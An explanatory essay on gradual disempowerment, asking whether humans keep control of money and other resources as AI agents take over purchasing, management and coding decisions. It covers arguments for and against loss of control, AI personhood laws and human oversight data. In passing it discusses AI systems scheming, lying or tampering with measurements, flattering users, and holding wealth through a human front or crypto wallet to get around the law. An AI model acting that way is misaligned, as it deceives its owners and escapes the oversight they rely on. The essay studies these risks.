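# Whether humans would keep control over resources as AI systems make more of the decisions

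## What keeping control means, and the two opposing arguments

Companies, public bodies and households increasingly let AI systems decide how to use resources such as money, land, energy, computing power and labour. Some researchers expect humans to stay in control because they own the resources, notice when things go wrong and can step in. Others think control could pass to AI systems by incremental handover, a long series of small transfers that each look reasonable at the time. The outcome is usually called gradual disempowerment, meaning that humanity permanently loses its influence without a sudden AI takeover.

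### A purchasing agent and a shop

In November 2026 Amazon added AI agents to AWS Marketplace, where businesses buy software. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes how a company gives its agent a budget and sets rules for which purchases a person must approve. Suppose a product manager asks the agent to build a website. The site needs a login page, which many companies buy from an outside vendor, so the agent picks a vendor, starts a free trial, perhaps pays for a month, and carries on building. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge of the marketplace, told Shao that nobody should have to approve that. The product manager may not know which login service to choose anyway. A firm can require a person to approve every purchase, or let agents buy a whole category of products alone.

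A human check is any point at which a person must approve, can review or can stop an automated decision. Each check has an oversight cost, which is the money, time or performance that a firm gives up by keeping the check or by making sure that the system does what the firm wants. In a June 2026 survey that Shao cites, 39% of business software buyers named security reviews as the biggest source of delay after choosing a vendor. Firms therefore have an ongoing reason to drop the checks on small purchases. This is less true of large purchases, at least for now. An executive at the compliance company Vanta expects a human always to take part in deals of seven figures or more.

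The firm keeps legal title to its money throughout, meaning the recognised right to own a resource, receive its income and direct its use. But it has given up some effective control, which belongs to whoever actually determines where the resource goes. The agent has effective control over the choice of login service, while the firm keeps it over the budget and the list of permitted categories.

Title and control are much more separate at Andon Market in San Francisco. Andon Labs, the AI start-up behind the shop, signed a three-year lease and then, Blooloop reports, handed the rest to an AI agent named Luna. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, and interviewed and hired the human staff. One of its poorer purchases gave Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) its title. Andon Labs also runs cafés this way, with a lead agent in charge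 of sub-agents for procurement, logistics and customer communications, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs still holds the lease, and presumably owns what Luna buys, but it makes very few of the decisions.

Even so, neither Andon Labs nor Amazon's customers have lost control in any lasting sense. They have delegated decisions to a system and kept the right to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational catastrophe, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence over consequential decisions and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI systems does not meet that standard, and neither does a temporary loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, takes a similar view of the individual user. It treats deferring to an AI system as a problem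 only when this leaves the user with, for instance, a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not really their own.

A right to take decisions back is of little use to people who cannot exercise it, and most writing on "loss of control" does not address what exercising it would require. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come true anyway, such as the sun rising. On this definition, people in control can set goals and later change them. They have a working loop of sensing what happens, deciding what to do next and intervening. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. The parts of the system they rely on, including AI agents, also pursue goals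 that fit well enough with their own.

On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. They can also keep control of what they care about, such as a steady food supply, without directing every AI system that contributes to it. Whether people keep control also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A firm that no longer chooses its login service, for example, may still choose its line of business.

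### Degrees of loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, humans stay well off, and may be far richer than today, but control a shrinking share of resources. In the absolute case, they can no longer secure basic needs. A person living comfortably on an allowance from an economy that no human directs would be disempowered only in the relative sense, and might not feel disempowered.

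Power concentration is a different outcome, in which a few humans gain control at the expense of the rest, though most people might find it hard to tell apart. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, imagined people handing more and more decisions to AI tools from the same two companies, which would increase the influence of those companies' owners. Most people would lose control in that scenario, but humanity as a whole would not, because some humans would still have it. Several critics of the gradual disempowerment argument think the evidence points to power concentration instead.

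### The argument for loss

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, give the shortest version, which they call loss of control via inferiority:

1. AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions.
2. So most decisions will probably go to AI systems.
3. Once AI systems make most of the decisions, humans no longer steer the future.
4. A future that humans do not steer will probably turn out badly for them.

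AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a companion page, counts cheapness and speed as part of "better", along with quality of thought. The move from step 1 to step 2 is then fairly ordinary, because a firm that can get purchasing decisions of the same quality for less money will mostly take them. The companion page also adds the premise that AI systems will often be able to take decisions nobody gave them, by manipulating the situation. The four-step version does not depend on such misbehaviour.

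The argument depends mostly on step 3. Grace and Young compare humans among advanced AI systems to a child monarch, who has all the official power but cannot use it well because the advisers are so much more competent. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult ally. The child's legal ownership is undisputed, but the child has to hire someone to run the company and cannot tell from interviews, references or work trials which applicants mean well and which only appear to.

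Grace and Young also list two replies. The first is that people already own software that far outperforms them, and it has not disempowered them, even where it makes many "decisions" on the way to doing what they want. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the user of a route planner still chooses the destination, whereas step 2 covers most decisions, presumably including choices of destination. The second reply is harder to answer. Companies are more competent than any individual, yet individuals keep track of which companies deserve trust and make them compete for customers. They could treat AI systems the same way.

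Step 4 also has critics. In a January 2025 comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. He compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence as a result of the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. Here Barnett disputes only whether the predicted loss of power would be bad, not whether it will happen.

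Kulveit and colleagues give a reason, missing from the four steps, why people could not simply take the decisions back. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests because they needed human participation to function. As AI systems replace human labour and thinking, that need goes away. This weakens explicit controls, such as votes and consumer choice, as well as the less visible tendency to serve human interests that came from depending on people. Decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and competitors displace those who resist. Changes in one part of society also reinforce changes in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which helps them to profit further. All this can happen without any AI system seeking power, and making each system faithful to its designers'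 intentions would not be enough to stop it. On their account, the result is an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they class as an existential catastrophe.

### The argument for persistence

The opposing argument also fits into four steps:

1. Humans hold legal title to resources, including the AI systems and what these earn.
2. Owners can see the results well enough to recognise the ones they dislike.
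3. Owners can change the system or replace it.
4. So AI systems can make most decisions while the outcomes stay within what their owners accept.

People who hold this view can accept that AI systems will decide better than humans and make most decisions, but they deny that humans would lose control as a result. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, argued this unusually explicitly in a 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues, using shareholders as his model. He conceded that shareholders know little about their companies' daily activities, but he saw no massive gap between what shareholders want and what companies do, and he said people are usually happy to buy shares.

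Roger's case depends on three conditions, all of which he thought likely to hold:

- AI systems are intent aligned, meaning that they try to do what the person they work for wants, at least to the point where their makers can easily prevent gross lying and tampering with measurements. Roger expects some of both regardless, as with companies today, and imagines an AI "police" that keeps the level low.
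- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong property rights before it is fairly confident that they are aligned with human values. AI-run entities might get the legal status of companies, but humans would own the surplus.
- No all-out global war threatens. Roger means a situation in which a conflict that could well destroy humanity, or go on for ever and consume all resources, seems like a good idea to the people who would start it.

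If the conditions hold, owners stay aware of what "their" AI systems do and can put them to other uses. Politicians can still change a system whose results are obviously bad, even if people no longer understand how it works. People keep choosing which culture they consume.

Roger acknowledged weak points in his argument. He put the chance that AI systems able to replace humans would scheme, or hide their own aims behind apparent cooperation, at perhaps 20%. Even without scheming, he saw perhaps a 10% chance of gross lying and tampering despite some effort to prevent it. On those figures, the honesty condition has a little more than a one-in-four chance of failing, which is high for the condition that matters most to the argument. He granted that ruling out war might assume the conclusion. He also agreed that if any condition failed, especially honesty, the feedback loops that Kulveit and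 colleagues describe would make it hard to restore. A co-author of the paper replied that AI systems may gain the power to make decisions about assets regardless of the law, and that owners already notice little of what their holdings do.

Roger thinks power concentration is likely, or else a more straightforward seizure of power by misaligned AI systems. He pictures AI-run companies belonging to shareholders, who collect most of the surplus and can spend it as they please, and he could not see how they would also lose their purchasing power. He called his position "very far from airtight". He asked for a simple story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems whose values no human endorses, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

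Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, reached a similar conclusion and then tried to write such a story. He guessed that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. His main reason is that few people would have to act to prevent it. Some dozens of people control the dominant states and the leading AI companies, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and few others to coordinate with. A slow process would also leave time to respond.

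Davidson's story starts with about twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs. Their AI systems do not seek power but are slightly misaligned, and firms that deploy them gain an advantage. People get used to letting the systems pursue preferences of their own. They come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-run risks, and they adopt ideologies that make sense of these changes. Careful investors hold on to their share for a while, but their numbers shrink. Davidson found the result more convincing than he had expected. But it requires the slight misalignment to survive for years while millions of very capable AI systems work on removing it, and he doubted that it would.

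*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, another early response, argues nearly the opposite. It expects people to voluntarily grant AI systems more and more power, even after developers have solved alignment to users, unless something more dramatic goes wrong first. The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both expect AI systems to make most decisions. They differ over whether owners would see enough, and act on what they see, for legal ownership to still give them control.

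### The debate since 2014

Much of this appears in two 2014 essays by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (May 2014), he observed that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the present. He thought AI could well change that, so that who holds resources shortly after human-level AI arrives might matter for a very long time.

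In August, Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, considered who would direct those resources. He wrote that human preferences have been almost the only goal-directed force shaping the future, though there are hints of others in large organisations. It would be surprising if PepsiCo controlled 30% of all resources and pursued a mission that interested no human, because it is made up of humans and the law requires them to act for other humans. Automating its management would remove the first of those reasons. He then imagined a minority of 7 billion humans managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, then 70 trillion. Even if all 7 billion took part, each would oversee a thousand workers, and later ten thousand. AI systems left to themselves would outnumber and outperform those that humans managed closely.

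Christiano considered the loss of human control the most speculative of his three impacts (the others were faster growth and falling wages). He also thought it the easiest to prevent through coordination, partly because regulating it would reduce people's welfare less than regulating the other two. Kulveit and colleagues are much more pessimistic about coordination because, they argue, the institutions that would do it are themselves changing.

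For about ten years the idea was mostly one part of larger arguments about AI risk. In August 2024, Grace and Young presented it as a separate argument with numbered steps. Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper in January 2025, and a shorter version appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. Other accounts of gradual risk dated 2025 include Krook's, where human autonomy declines slowly until it reaches a tipping point, and Kasirzadeh's, where many less severe harms from AI accumulate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this whole group of accounts.

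In 2026 the thesis reached a wider public. CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* in October. In the survey of 272 experts, one respondent cited gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values as grounds for a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and 5% even with pragmatic mitigations. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, approaches the thesis as a sceptic of sudden takeover. Today's agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and he thinks this gap protects against a takeover for now. But most ways of closing the gap involve reorganising human work around what AI systems can handle, which worries him more than a takeover does.

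### The links between owning and deciding

The two arguments consider the same requirements for human control but disagree about how many will be met. First, humans have to keep legal ownership of what AI systems earn. Control also depends on how many decisions people hand over and how fast that share grows. An agent that knows far more than its owner may in practice settle even the questions the owner kept. Owners also have to notice bad decisions and be able to step in while it still helps, without sacrificing more than they are willing to. Competition affects all of these requirements, since firms and countries that keep human checks may fall behind those that drop them. Finally, ownership depends on enforcement by the state, which might have less reason to protect people whose work it no longer needs.

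Humans could keep control even if some of these conditions fail, as long as the others hold well enough to make up for them. Owners who notice very little could still be safe if the state inspects on their behalf, and slow correction does less damage where people have handed over few decisions.

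## Ownership: who receives and may spend what AI systems earn

When someone buys a candle at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that the AI agent Luna runs, the money goes to the company behind the shop, not to Luna, because the sale is a contract between the customer and that company. The company first pays costs such as stock, wages, rent and fees for using AI models, which are income for another company with its own shareholders. The government taxes the remaining profit, and the directors decide how much of the rest to pay out as dividends and how much to keep in the business. Shareholders then pay tax on their dividends. Many shareholders are pension funds or other companies, so the money may pass through other organizations before it reaches a person.

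Suppose the shop takes in $100 and has costs of $60. US federal tax at 21% takes $8.40 of the $40 profit. If the directors pay out $10 to shareholders, the company keeps $21.60, which makes the shares worth more. Every dollar has gone to a person, a government or an organisation that people own, but the shareholders themselves can spend only $10 of the $100. Whoever manages the business chooses how to spend the $60 and usually has a large say over the $21.60. Because shareholders are entitled only to what is left after costs, a manager who buys more computing power than the shop needs can reduce their income without violating anyone's ownership rights.

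Katja Grace thought this arrangement could hold AI systems back considerably. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), written two years before she co-wrote the four-step argument for loss of control, points out that people get most of their power from the society around them. An average American today can order drinks from overseas, while a Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. An AI system somewhat cleverer than a person would therefore gain influence much as people do, by selling its work and spending the proceeds. But people would probably own the system, and they would probably pay it no wages, since it doesn't need them as motivation. If the proceeds go to its owners, the system can accumulate little wealth of its own.

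Grace accepted that AI systems could gain a little influence that nobody gave them. For example, a system that writes advertisements could word them so that they also slightly further its own goals. She also thought that AI systems might take power in the long run if they kept getting more capable and nothing else changed. Her argument seems sound as an account of whether AI systems would get rich. But the argument for loss of control depends only on AI systems making most of the decisions, and they can decide how to spend money they don't own, as Luna can with the $60.

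### What an AI system can own today

AI systems currently cannot legally own property, make contracts in their own names or sue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin's summary that the law does not treat AI agents as bearers of rights or responsibilities. But under a uniform law on electronic transactions that nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract between their users even if no person reviewed the terms. So when the AI agent Luna orders too many candles, the company using it owes the supplier. Companies can own property, make contracts and sue because the law treats them as persons, but a Delaware corporation must have human directors.

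Several US states have gone further and denied AI legal personhood by statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Utah's law stops courts and government bodies from recognising any nonhuman entity as a person, including lakes, plants and AI, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood*. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the law on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

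Tennessee joined them in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state code. The votes were 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists among the sponsors' reasons that companies had begun to name AI-powered robots as chief executives.

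Other states are still considering bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes its sponsor as telling a reporter that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". The last step listed in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) is from 21 April, when the bill was waiting for a floor vote. Ohio's bill goes further than most. It would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business, marrying or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The Ohio Legislature's record showed it still in a House committee in March 2026. Missouri has a similar bill, and Washington and South Carolina have bills on personhood. The Regulatory Review listed all three as pending in June, but its list may be out of date, because it also listed Tennessee's bill as pending two months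 after it became law. The newest proposal is from Kentucky, where Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September, as James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports.

These laws give human owners only limited help. Their sponsors mostly want to stop companies from blaming accidents on software and people from marrying it, so keeping AI income in human hands is mostly a by-product. Only the Ohio and Missouri bills address who may run a company, and a law like Tennessee's would probably not affect an arrangement like Luna's, since Luna claims no rights. The Regulatory Review criticizes the laws for having no expiry date or required scientific review. Those omissions make the laws more durable, but any later legislature can still repeal them.

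### Companies with AI systems in charge

Companies count as legal persons, so an AI system could get most of the benefits of personhood by running one. The legal scholars Lynn LoPucki and Shawn Bayern argue that US law already allows this. In Bayern's version, someone founds a limited liability company and signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a program decides. The founder then resigns, leaving the company with no human members. Many states by default dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, so the scheme depends on whether the agreement can override that rule. So far, the idea has been argued in law reviews more than it has been put into practice.

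Wyoming and Tennessee have statutes that recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that govern themselves through software rules, usually on a blockchain. Tennessee therefore lets software govern a registered organisation, but another of its laws denies that software is a person. These two Tennessee laws seem compatible, because the organisation has the legal rights and the software only runs it.

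Arbel and colleagues would make such companies a standard legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Identifiable humans, listed in a public register, would own each A-corp, and AI systems would run it. The A-corp could own property, make contracts and sue, and every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate. The owner would give the master key to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other AI systems. For example, one might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would only have to check that the permission covers the transaction.

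The design is meant to make AI systems accountable. They copy themselves, split up and disappear, so after an accident nobody may be able to tell which one was responsible, but an A-corp has assets that a court can take. Its AI managers need money and computing power whatever their goals, so they have a reason to avoid paying damages and to keep the master key away from systems with other goals. Careless A-corps would lose their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues think it may eventually be wise to require anyone who deploys a capable agent to do so through an A-corp.

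They also address the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources until AI systems controlled much of the economy. They compare this with what would happen without A-corps, where there is a good chance that the returns from automation would go to the few companies that develop the technology. A government can tax A-corps and redistribute the money, perhaps with less harm to incentives than taxing people, since AI systems may not value leisure. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical sectors, or let them grow only as they build a record of trustworthiness.

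Almost all of this relies on the state and very little on the human owners, which is odd for a design that puts humans in charge of the shares. A footnote shows why. If the AI manager's aims differ from the owner's, the owner might simply take all the assets as dividends and close the company. In that case ownership gives the human control, as intended. But if the A-corp is doing well, Arbel and colleagues expect that the owner might rationally give the AI systems a kind of salary, in the form of permission to use some of the assets for their own goals. Grace's argument assumed that AI systems would earn no wages, but under this arrangement they would earn them with the owner's full consent, and part of the economy would start to serve purposes that no human chose.

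Two of the three, Goldstein and Salib, have since defended the institutions they rely on. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that writers on gradual disempowerment underestimate how markets and democracy have kept liberal societies going despite earlier predictions of crisis.

### Millidge's case against relying on capital

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks that even if humans start out owning everything and nobody turns violent, they would not by default live as rentiers, owning an economy to which they contribute little. Some people expect that outcome, and Millidge considers it possible. He compares humans to Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and ran the governments when the Industrial Revolution began, and lost its dominance within one or two centuries.

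Part of Millidge's explanation is that the valuable kinds of capital changed. Land had been the main productive asset, but factories and railways then grew much faster. Computing power, AI systems and assets nobody has thought of yet could outgrow today's main assets in the same way. He doubts that investors could protect themselves by owning a little of everything. Index funds follow established companies, while much of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new ones. Investors cannot buy a share of every start-up even now, and fast-growing firms often need little outside money.

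Millidge also argues that owners cannot capture all the value their capital creates. Invented figures can illustrate his reasoning. A landlord who knows that a field yields $100 of grain and that the tenant needs $60 to live can charge $40, leaving the tenant nothing to save. But when a manufacturer wants the same field for a factory that will earn $500 after other costs, the landlord, who doesn't know factories, asks for $80, and the manufacturer keeps $420. To capture all the value, human owners would have to act as a single monopolist that knew what capital was worth to every AI system using it. Otherwise, independent AI agents would build up capital of their own.

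Millidge says that even a 1% leak would dilute the original owners' share geometrically, and that keeping control of a fast-growing economy is essentially mathematically impossible without complete capture. He gives no formula, but a simple model is enough to check the claim. Suppose humans own everything at first, everyone reinvests all their income, and a fraction $\lambda$ of the return on human capital leaks to AI systems. If total capital grows at rate $r$, human capital grows at $(1-\lambda)r$. Once total capital has grown $G$-fold, the human share is

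$$s = G^{-\lambda}$$

| Share of returns that leaks | Human share after 100-fold growth | Human share after million-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 87% |
| 10% | 63% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% |

Millidge is right that the human share would shrink, but a 1% leak in the returns on human capital would hardly matter until growth became astronomical. A 50% leak would be very serious, and Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value. Even then, humans would get richer in absolute terms, with ten times as much capital after 100-fold growth. Millidge agrees that people might live far better than now while their share shrinks towards zero over decades or centuries.

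He adds that investors have little control over companies even while they own them. Managers know more, care more about the particular firm and have wider legal powers, so owners can mostly only prevent the worst abuses. With AI managers, he expects the practical point of no return to come well before humans lose their majority of the capital, and this part of his argument holds even if no capital leaks out of human ownership. He proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. He sees little direct economic reason to build them, though commercial pressure might gradually make AI systems more autonomous.

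### Owners who contribute nothing

Christiano's 2014 essay on capital accumulation reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He began with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources also controls what those resources produce, so someone with 1% of the world's wealth who reinvested everything would keep 1% indefinitely. Real fortunes do not behave this way, and he thought the main reason was that the most important resource is people and nobody can own the next generation. Machines can be owned, so once they do the work, the naive model might become roughly true, and humans could keep their shares without supplying labour or even useful decisions. They would have to keep saving, though, because the share of anyone who spent more would shrink. Christiano found this plausible but far from certain, and he worried that the transition might also shift a lot of influence to machines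 with alien values.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a later version by the blogger No Set Gauge. In it, AI takes over all labour, including founding companies, and everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, so existing fortunes all grow at the same rate. If that is right, it also weakens Millidge's point about index funds, because an AI adviser could find and buy into promising new firms.

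There is some evidence that owners can do well without managing anything. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell, cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, and that the larger ones did better. Piketty attributed this to larger funds hiring better managers and having more investments to choose from. Trammell writes that as long as this continues, capital will increasingly belong to heirs rather than entrepreneurs. However, the endowments delegated to human professionals, whom they could compare with one another and take to court.

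Both sides tend to skip over who would receive the leaked value. In the Industrial Revolution it went to manufacturers, who were free people with property rights. An AI system that starts a successful company today does so as someone's property or under someone's account, so what the old owners lose goes to whoever owns the AI system. That would concentrate power, perhaps to an extreme degree, but humans would still own the wealth. Millidge's dilution would reduce humanity's total share only if AI systems can keep wealth for themselves, either because the law changes or because they evade it.

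*Dos Capital*, a reply to forecasts of permanent human wealth, grants that the conclusion follows from the premises but questions the assumption that humans keep most of the capital. A commenter on the forum copy of Millidge's essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, offers one answer. The commenter argues that if developers find a competitive way to align AI systems, human owners will not be at a disadvantage in knowledge or have trouble with disloyal managers. It would be as if aristocrats with a given share of the capital had also had the same share of industrialists and workers, all entirely devoted to enriching them. No real aristocracy had that, so the decline of aristocracies is limited evidence about aligned AI, though it remains a decent guide to what might happen with AI systems that are only roughly aligned.

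### What happened to owners who lived on rents

Millidge cites no historical evidence for the comparison, and the record is mixed. Another commenter objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. A third replied that that average counts only the survivors. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles among 170 to 190 million people, and very few of their descendants live on rents from land.

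Owners who lost all their property at once mostly lost it to the state. Revolutionary France confiscated and sold the land of nobles who had fled abroad, while many who stayed kept theirs. Russia's new government abolished landlords' property without compensation in 1917. Under American occupation after 1945, Japan's government forced absentee landlords to sell their land to it at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. In each case the owners had legal title, but the people who then controlled the state refused to uphold it.

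Many of Britain's landowning families lost their estates without any such confiscation. Cheap imported grain pushed farm rents down from the 1870s, death duties rose from 1894, and many families sold, especially after the First World War. Families whose land lay in the path of a growing city did much better. The Grosvenors, whose fields became Mayfair and Belgravia in London, are still among the richest people in the country. They kept their wealth mostly because of where their land was, since many equally idle owners of farmland had to sell.

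Some British owners lost power but stayed very rich, including many members of the House of Lords, which gave up its veto over most legislation in 1911. Monarchs are a more extreme case. A guest in an interview by Robert Wiblin asked how kings who in principle owned everything became figureheads with a small part of the surplus. He suspected that if a small group of human owners neither produced nor decided anything, their property rights might not be respected. He did not think this was inevitable, because supporting them would cost very little. But kings may be a poor example of gradual loss. Revolutionaries executed Louis XVI, and according to one critic of the comparison, British kings later gave way partly to avoid the same fate. If so, the parallel with AI would be violent takeovers in some countries and peaceful surrender in the rest.

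### Rights in law and power in fact

Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, agreed with Fabien Roger that AI systems would not get strong legal property rights. But he expected competitive pressure to give them decision-making power anyway, and thought that overseeing them would be hard. Of Roger's three conditions, he expected the one about AI rights to matter most and to fail first. He also mentioned a proposal to pay AI systems for revealing that they are misaligned, which made sense to him case by case, but he wondered what would happen if people made many such payments over the next few years.

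Another participant in the exchange pointed out that an AI system could receive and spend money without any rights if a willing person lent it a bank account and a legal identity. The money would legally belong to that person, who might let the AI system make the decisions in return for a share. With a cryptocurrency wallet, the AI system may not need such a person, since whoever holds the key can spend the funds.

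If an AI system relies on a human front, however, that person can empty the account at any time, and the AI system has no standing to sue. An AI manager likewise has no recourse if the owner closes its A-corp. Under present law, an AI system can hold wealth only while some human cooperates, or in forms that courts and banks do not recognise, and this limit is probably the law's best feature for humans. Laws that gave AI systems enforceable property rights would remove it, and the personhood bans at least make it harder for that change to happen by accident.

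For the shareholder, title means that a court will put their claim ahead of the AI system's, and that they may collect dividends, sell the shares or vote to replace the management. In the shop with $100 of sales, title covers the $10 dividend. The shareholder cannot learn from title alone whether the other spending was sensible or what they would have earned under a better manager. Title also protects them only against losing property without their consent. One forum commenter expected AI systems much smarter than today's firms to take people's property without breaking the rules, through manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying for new laws. An owner who signs a bad contract has exercised their ownership rights, and a court will normally enforce the contract.

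## Handing over: how much people delegate to AI systems now, and how the share grows

Owners also give up decisions voluntarily, usually a few at a time. Suppose a firm starts using an AI agent to buy office supplies. An incremental handover could run through five stages:

1. The agent suggests what to buy, and an employee places the order.
2. The agent prepares each order, and the employee approves it with a click.
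3. The employee approves orders in bulk, for example everything under $50 from known suppliers.
4. The agent places all orders, and the employee looks only at exceptions, such as unusually high prices.
5. Nobody reviews the orders.

At first the employee gives up very little control, because every order needs their approval. After a few hundred good orders, approving each one starts to feel pointless, and letting cheap orders through automatically saves most of the time at little risk. As the firm grows, the agent may place more orders than anyone could read, so it makes sense to review only the unusual ones. If nearly all of those turn out to be fine, the employee stops checking, or moves to another job and nobody takes over the task.

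A firm could reverse any of these steps after a run of bad orders, but with each step it finds out about mistakes later. An employee who approves every order can catch a mistake before the firm pays. One who reviews only exceptions sees the mistake only if the order looks unusual. When nobody reviews orders, the firm has to wait for a complaint, an audit or a surprising bill, and by then it may have no employee who knows what office supplies should cost.

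A simple calculation shows why firms keep checks on large purchases and drop them on small ones. Let $p$ be the probability that an order is wrong, $d$ the fraction of wrong orders that a reviewer would catch, $L$ the loss from a wrong order and $c$ the cost of one review. The review pays for itself if

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

Suppose an AI agent gets one order in a thousand wrong, an employee reviewing the orders would catch half of the mistakes, and each review takes $2 of the employee's time. Reviewing an order is then worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $4,000. If a better agent gets only one order in ten thousand wrong, the threshold rises to $40,000, and the firm hands over much larger orders without becoming more tolerant of risk. Boredom also raises the threshold, because bored reviewers catch fewer mistakes.

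The calculation leaves out some benefits of reviewing orders. Reviewing keeps an employee in practice, for instance, and one odd order may reveal a fault that affects hundreds of others. A fault in a popular model could also cause the same bad purchase at thousands of firms on the same day, and each firm would count only its own loss. So a firm can do the calculation correctly and still drop checks that were worth keeping.

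*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to public institutions. Once officials treat human deliberation as a bottleneck, they have reason to bypass it. Each bypass weakens the staff's ability to judge, which makes the next one more reasonable. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These timescales depend on how strong Sahoo assumes the feedback to be and are not based on data from a real institution, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not much use as a forecast.

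Figures on delegation measure how many decisions people have passed to AI systems, but not whether people have lost control. Evidence of lost control might be a firm that tried to take decisions back and could not, or one that no longer knew which decisions its agents were making.

### Approvals and interruptions in coding

Programmers have gone further through these stages than most people, and their tools keep records of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission before each action by default, though users could allow all actions without being asked.

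Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, and 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but they may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correcting. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how closely users are watching. Someone who interrupts one turn in eleven may or may not have followed the other ten,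 whereas someone who approves each command has at least had it on the screen.

In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or a correction, and in another 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. This probably helps, but it means that the agent partly determines which decisions reach a person.

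The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by just one turn in a thousand nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic's employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

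Agents built by other companies showed a similar pattern. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Overall, 73% of actions seemed to have a person in the loop, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for involvement as upper bounds. But Claude also had no access to reviews that happened later in customers' own systems, so it may have missed some involvement. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result by running it. Trust may grow more slowly in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

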